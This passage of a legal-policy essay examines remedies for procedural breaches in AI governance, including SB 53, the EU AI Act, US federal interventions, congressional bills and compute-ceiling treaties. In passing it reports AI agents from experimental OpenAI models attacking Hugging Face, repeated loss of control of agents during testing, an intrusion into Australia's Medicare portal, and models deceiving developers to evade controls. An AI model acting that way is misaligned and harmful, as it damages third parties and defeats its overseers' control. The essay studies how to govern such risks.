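The claim that a procedural breach leads only to a declaration rests on two cases at the International Court of Justice. That court also ordered the United States to review the convictions of death-row prisoners because of a missing procedural step, and the Court of Justice of the European Union fined Ireland over a missing assessment without asking whether it had caused a loss. A legislature or a treaty can attach any consequence to a skipped procedure. But customary law attaches very few, and the United States and China would probably avoid even a declaration, because neither accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction.

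On proof of harm, the sceptic has to account for incidents that are easy to trace. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. Nobody had to infer the culprit from statistics, as B would with a rise in online fraud. Since the 2025 climate opinion, a claimant may also be able to establish a breach without proving harm. Still, the attack hardly shows that proof arrives in time. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

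How much a declaration hurts the state in breach depends on how others respond. If a court had already found A in breach, B could suspend a trade concession with much less risk of acting unlawfully itself. The gain from building first is also less fixed than the sceptic assumes, because much of it comes from getting ahead of rivals. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Many of them would presumably accept a slower pace if everyone had to keep to it. That weakens the sceptic's premise about gains but supports the conclusion, since a declaration against one state does not restrain the others.

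Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a duty can change behaviour without a sanction. Singapore redrew its shoreline after a joint study, although no court had found it in breach. A government that hasn't noticed a danger, or is undecided, may well change its plans once somebody has studied them. The argument is much stronger when a government or company knows the risk and is determined to go ahead. Leading AI developers look more like this, because they have warned about the dangers of their own technology for years while continuing to build it.

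### A state that follows every step

Suppose that A follows every required procedure this time. Its regulators study a planned model and estimate a 2 per cent chance that it will help someone black out the power grids of several countries. A sends the study to every government, waits six months, holds talks in good faith and agrees to guard the model's weights better. Most of the other governments still object, but A allows the training to go ahead.

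No procedural remedy applies, because A has broken no procedural duty. A is in the position Uruguay would have reached if it had notified Argentina on time and waited for the talks to fail. Better courts, faster interim orders or heavier fines for skipped assessments would not help B here.

B can still argue that A broke its substantive duty to take appropriate measures against the harm. A's own study proves that it knew about the danger, so B has a good case if A ignored a cheap precaution. If A took every precaution short of stopping, B's case is much harder, because the Prevention Articles set no level of risk at which a state must stop. Article 10 lists factors for the two sides to weigh in their talks, such as the degree of risk, the importance of the activity and the cost of prevention, but gives them no weights. A would reply that the model will speed up medical research and will most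 likely do no harm. States defend building nuclear power stations with similar reasoning, and international law generally allows it.

National law can have the same gap. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (*Fortune*, 2026) report that OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for cyber risk. This is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework and means that the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI released the model. Its safeguards may have justified the release, but California's AI safety law required safeguards for release only to the extent that OpenAI's own policies did. The US Supreme Court's remark that the law on environmental statements prohibits uninformed rather than unwise decisions would apply here too.

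### What procedure can do

Procedural duties are still useful, because anyone who wants to set a limit has to know roughly where the danger lies, and at present the companies hold most of that knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may entrench useless rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design and publish their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended this approach under the slogan "trust but verify".

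Recorded knowledge of a risk also removes the excuse that nobody could have known about it. California's complaint against OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack entirely foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had itself been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Similarly, a government that has received an impact assessment cannot use that excuse if a danger described in the assessment later occurs.

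Procedural duties are also easier to agree on. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills then moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of that controversy. SB 53 became law a year after the veto. New York's legislature put a similar ban on unreasonably risky models into its RAISE Act, but amendments agreed with the governor removed it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS sees signs of a consensus among American states and other jurisdictions on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

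Agreement required concessions, though. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53's sponsors responded to opponents by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and by raising the developer revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The duties may therefore have been easy to agree on partly because they require little.

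Procedural breaches are also easy to detect, at least when the duty is to publish something. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looked for those tiers in the documents for OpenAI's next three major releases and found none. This check required no access to the models. The group accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law. OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident in its compliance, and said the framework explains how its existing safety practices meet regulatory requirements.

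It is much harder to check whether a published assessment is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), pointed out that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law also discourages precise commitments, because a company must follow the rules it writes for itself and takes on more legal risk when those rules are specific. The Midas Project, for example, would have had nothing to look for if OpenAI had never mentioned tiers.

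### How a limit, a penalty or an approval power changes the remedy

A legislature or treaty can put one of these behind a procedural duty:

- A substantive limit, such as a ceiling on the computing power of a training run or a safety standard that every model has to meet.
- A penalty for the procedural breach itself.
- A power to withhold approval, so that a company cannot train or release a model until an authority agrees.

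In *Pulp Mills*, the Court refused to order the Orion mill dismantled because Uruguay would have been free to build it even after following every required step. If the river treaty had limited the size of mills and Orion had exceeded the limit, Uruguay could not have built it without breaching the treaty, and dismantling it would have given Argentina only what it was owed under the treaty. If Uruguay had needed the river commission's consent, it could not have argued that the talks would have changed nothing. For AI, either a substantive limit or an approval power would give a claimant a much stronger argument for deleting a model's weights.

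A court can penalize a company or state for skipping a required step without deciding what the assessment would have found or how the talks would have ended. That makes penalties the natural answer to the problem of proof. But a company or state that takes every required step and then proceeds owes no penalty, so only a substantive limit or an authority willing to refuse permission can restrain it.

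### Fines in Europe, California and New York

The laws already on the books mostly rely on penalties.

| Law | Start date | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, once it is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
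| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

The European rules are the strongest of the three. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, which can be before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The duty to reduce risks is substantive, though it sets no fixed limit. The Commission can demand further safety measures, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company with €40 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion if it refused.

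The Act is weakest before a model is released. The developer has to notify the Commission, but no standstill period requires it to wait for an answer. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the models that attacked Hugging Face and broke into Australia's Medicare portal were experimental.

California's penalties are much smaller by comparison. Under SB 53, a large developer owes a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a court accepted all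 three of the Midas Project's original accusations as separate violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, which a company racing to release a model could treat as a small fee.

The reporting duty has another gap, similar to the problem in the law between states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under the state laws, an event generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury. An exception covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Unless that exception applied, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to California under SB 53, because nobody was hurt. Because the duty is meant to produce early warnings, it should not depend on someone having been hurt.

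California had to use other powers to find out more. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state says OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

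Bonta sued in November. The cover page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and doesn't mention SB 53. That choice makes sense whatever the court decides, because SB 53's penalty section provides for fines, while the state wants the developer to change how it tests its models and is seeking an injunction and an order to remove the danger. Nuisance law, which is much older, is also substantive: liability depends on whether the conduct endangers the public, not on whether the company published the right document.

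### The order against Anthropic in June 2026

The federal government acted faster than any court. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) recounts how it forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the market on 12 June 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu explains that the Commerce Department used an export law to do this because of the models' hacking abilities. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic put the models back on sale on 1 July, 19 days later, whereas the International Court of Justice took 70 days to refuse Argentina's request for a halt.

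Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted organisations. RANE, in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. RANE also warns that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, which is a serious objection to any approval power that only one country uses.

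So a government can stop a frontier model almost at once, but the June intervention lacked a procedure. Axios, in *AI+ Government*, described federal policy at the time as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact, and its writer suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of its models. Without a published test or a written assessment, outsiders could not easily tell whether the suspicion was right. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though not in this way.

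The legal basis for mandatory licensing is also shaky. The president's June order on frontier models disclaims any such licensing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that by early August the administration had reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for reviewing new models but declined to publish it. Developers cannot plan around unpublished criteria, and other governments cannot rely on them.

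### The bills before Congress

Congress is considering putting these powers into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies most directly on approval, since a company could not release an advanced model until the government agreed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it depends mainly on procedure backed by a power to block. The version she and others introduced in July already let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. That version also closed the reporting gap in the state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act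 Section by Section* (2026) shows that the bill's list of critical safety incidents included loss of control without requiring an injury.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, combines all three kinds of backing. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release, which would cover experimental models that the EU's rules largely miss. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

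That last power comes closest to solving the problem of full compliance, because a company could assess its model perfectly, publish everything and still have to stop. But most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for four successive training runs of four months each. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, so during those 18 months the government could stop a model but would lack most of the means to identify which ones it should stop.

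An approval power also depends on the agency that exercises it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed a proposal for a similar approval requirement and concluded that it would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If the agency lacks the staff to test each new model, it must either delay them all or approve models it hasn't understood. The institute thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

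None of these bills had passed by early December, and companies are lobbying over them. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now.

Even the strongest of these bills would only let the American government restrain American companies, which limits its value to state B. If state A assesses a risk, consults everyone and proceeds, the authority that approves the model is A's own government. B would benefit from a careful regulator in A, as other countries would benefit from a strict SAFE AI Act, but it would have no right to demand that the regulator refuse approval. In the case of the June order, foreign governments did not decide when the models became unavailable or when they returned.

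### Treaties with and without a ceiling

Only an international limit, or an international authority with power to refuse, would bind A itself. The main AI treaty so far, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, provides neither. Opened for signature in September 2024, it requires its parties to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each decides for itself. They report periodically to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means that they choose, so B could not take A to court under the convention without A's agreement. The convention also exempts national security and largely excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use.

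By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. The institute, a research organisation in California, expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic if it is built with present methods. The limit is a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and companies had already exceeded it for leading models several years earlier. Smaller runs could continue under monitoring, and states would have to keep large clusters of AI chips where inspectors can check them.

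The ceiling would simplify almost every part of B's claim over an unassessed training run. B would have to prove only that the run exceeded 10^24 operations, and not harm, a risk of harm or what an assessment would have found. A could not defend itself by showing that it had fully complied with the procedure. A would be in breach for as long as the run continued, so B could ask for cessation. After the run, B could ask A to delete the weights, because A had promised that such a model would not exist.

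A ceiling on computing power has its own weaknesses. Computing power is only a proxy for danger, so the ceiling would ban some harmless models too. The ceiling also loosens over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after four years a run at the ceiling would produce what had once taken 16 times as much computation. The institute's draft therefore also restricts some AI research, but research is harder to inspect than a data centre, and restrictions on it are much harder to accept. A state could still hide a training run or leave the treaty. A court order alone would not stop a determined state, so the draft relies on inspection and pressure from the other parties.

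Governments may never agree to a ceiling like this. The bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act failed even within single American states. But the range of respectable opinion has moved. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for American government support in coordinating a treaty with China to slow AI development. A higher ceiling, or one that applied only after agreed warning signs, would be less safe but more likely to win agreement. Procedural duties would help, because states cannot enforce a ceiling unless they declare their training runs and let others check the declarations.

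### Why strict liability comes too late

States that refuse a ceiling might accept strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This is appealing after *Pulp Mills* because A would be liable for harm even if it had fully followed the procedure. Companies that expected to pay for disasters would also have a reason to prevent them.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give liability a useful but secondary role. Courts treat the breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so liability can make a procedural duty more costly to ignore. It can also adapt to new technology faster than regulators can write rules. One of their hypothetical cases, in which a company tests a model that produces a computer worm and the worm escapes, now looks much more realistic.

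But strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. The victim still has to trace the harm to a particular model, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Van der Merwe and his co-authors also point out that lawsuits can take years or decades, and that a company cannot pay more than it has.

The limit on what a company can pay matters most for the most serious risks. Suppose that a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that its developer is worth $300 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $300 billion, so its expected loss is only $3 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend up to $3 billion on removing the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $100 billion. Higher damages would not strengthen this incentive, because the company would already be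 bankrupt.

Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could cover some of the rest. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks at nuclear power, where private insurers cover part of the risk and states often back them, and at schemes that compensate people injured by vaccines. Insurers can also demand precautions before covering a project, which gives liability some effect before any harm occurs. But insurers need to estimate the risk, and Tran stresses how little anyone knows about the likelihood or severity of AI disasters. She also asks why the public should underwrite a private technology that may not produce a public good, and doubts that rival states will cooperate on a common fund.

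Strict liability is rare between states. The best-known example is the 1972 Space Liability Convention, which requires a state that launches an object to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars under the convention and other rules, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981. The payment was a reasonable way to settle a clean-up bill, but it gave Canada no say over whether the Soviet Union launched another reactor.
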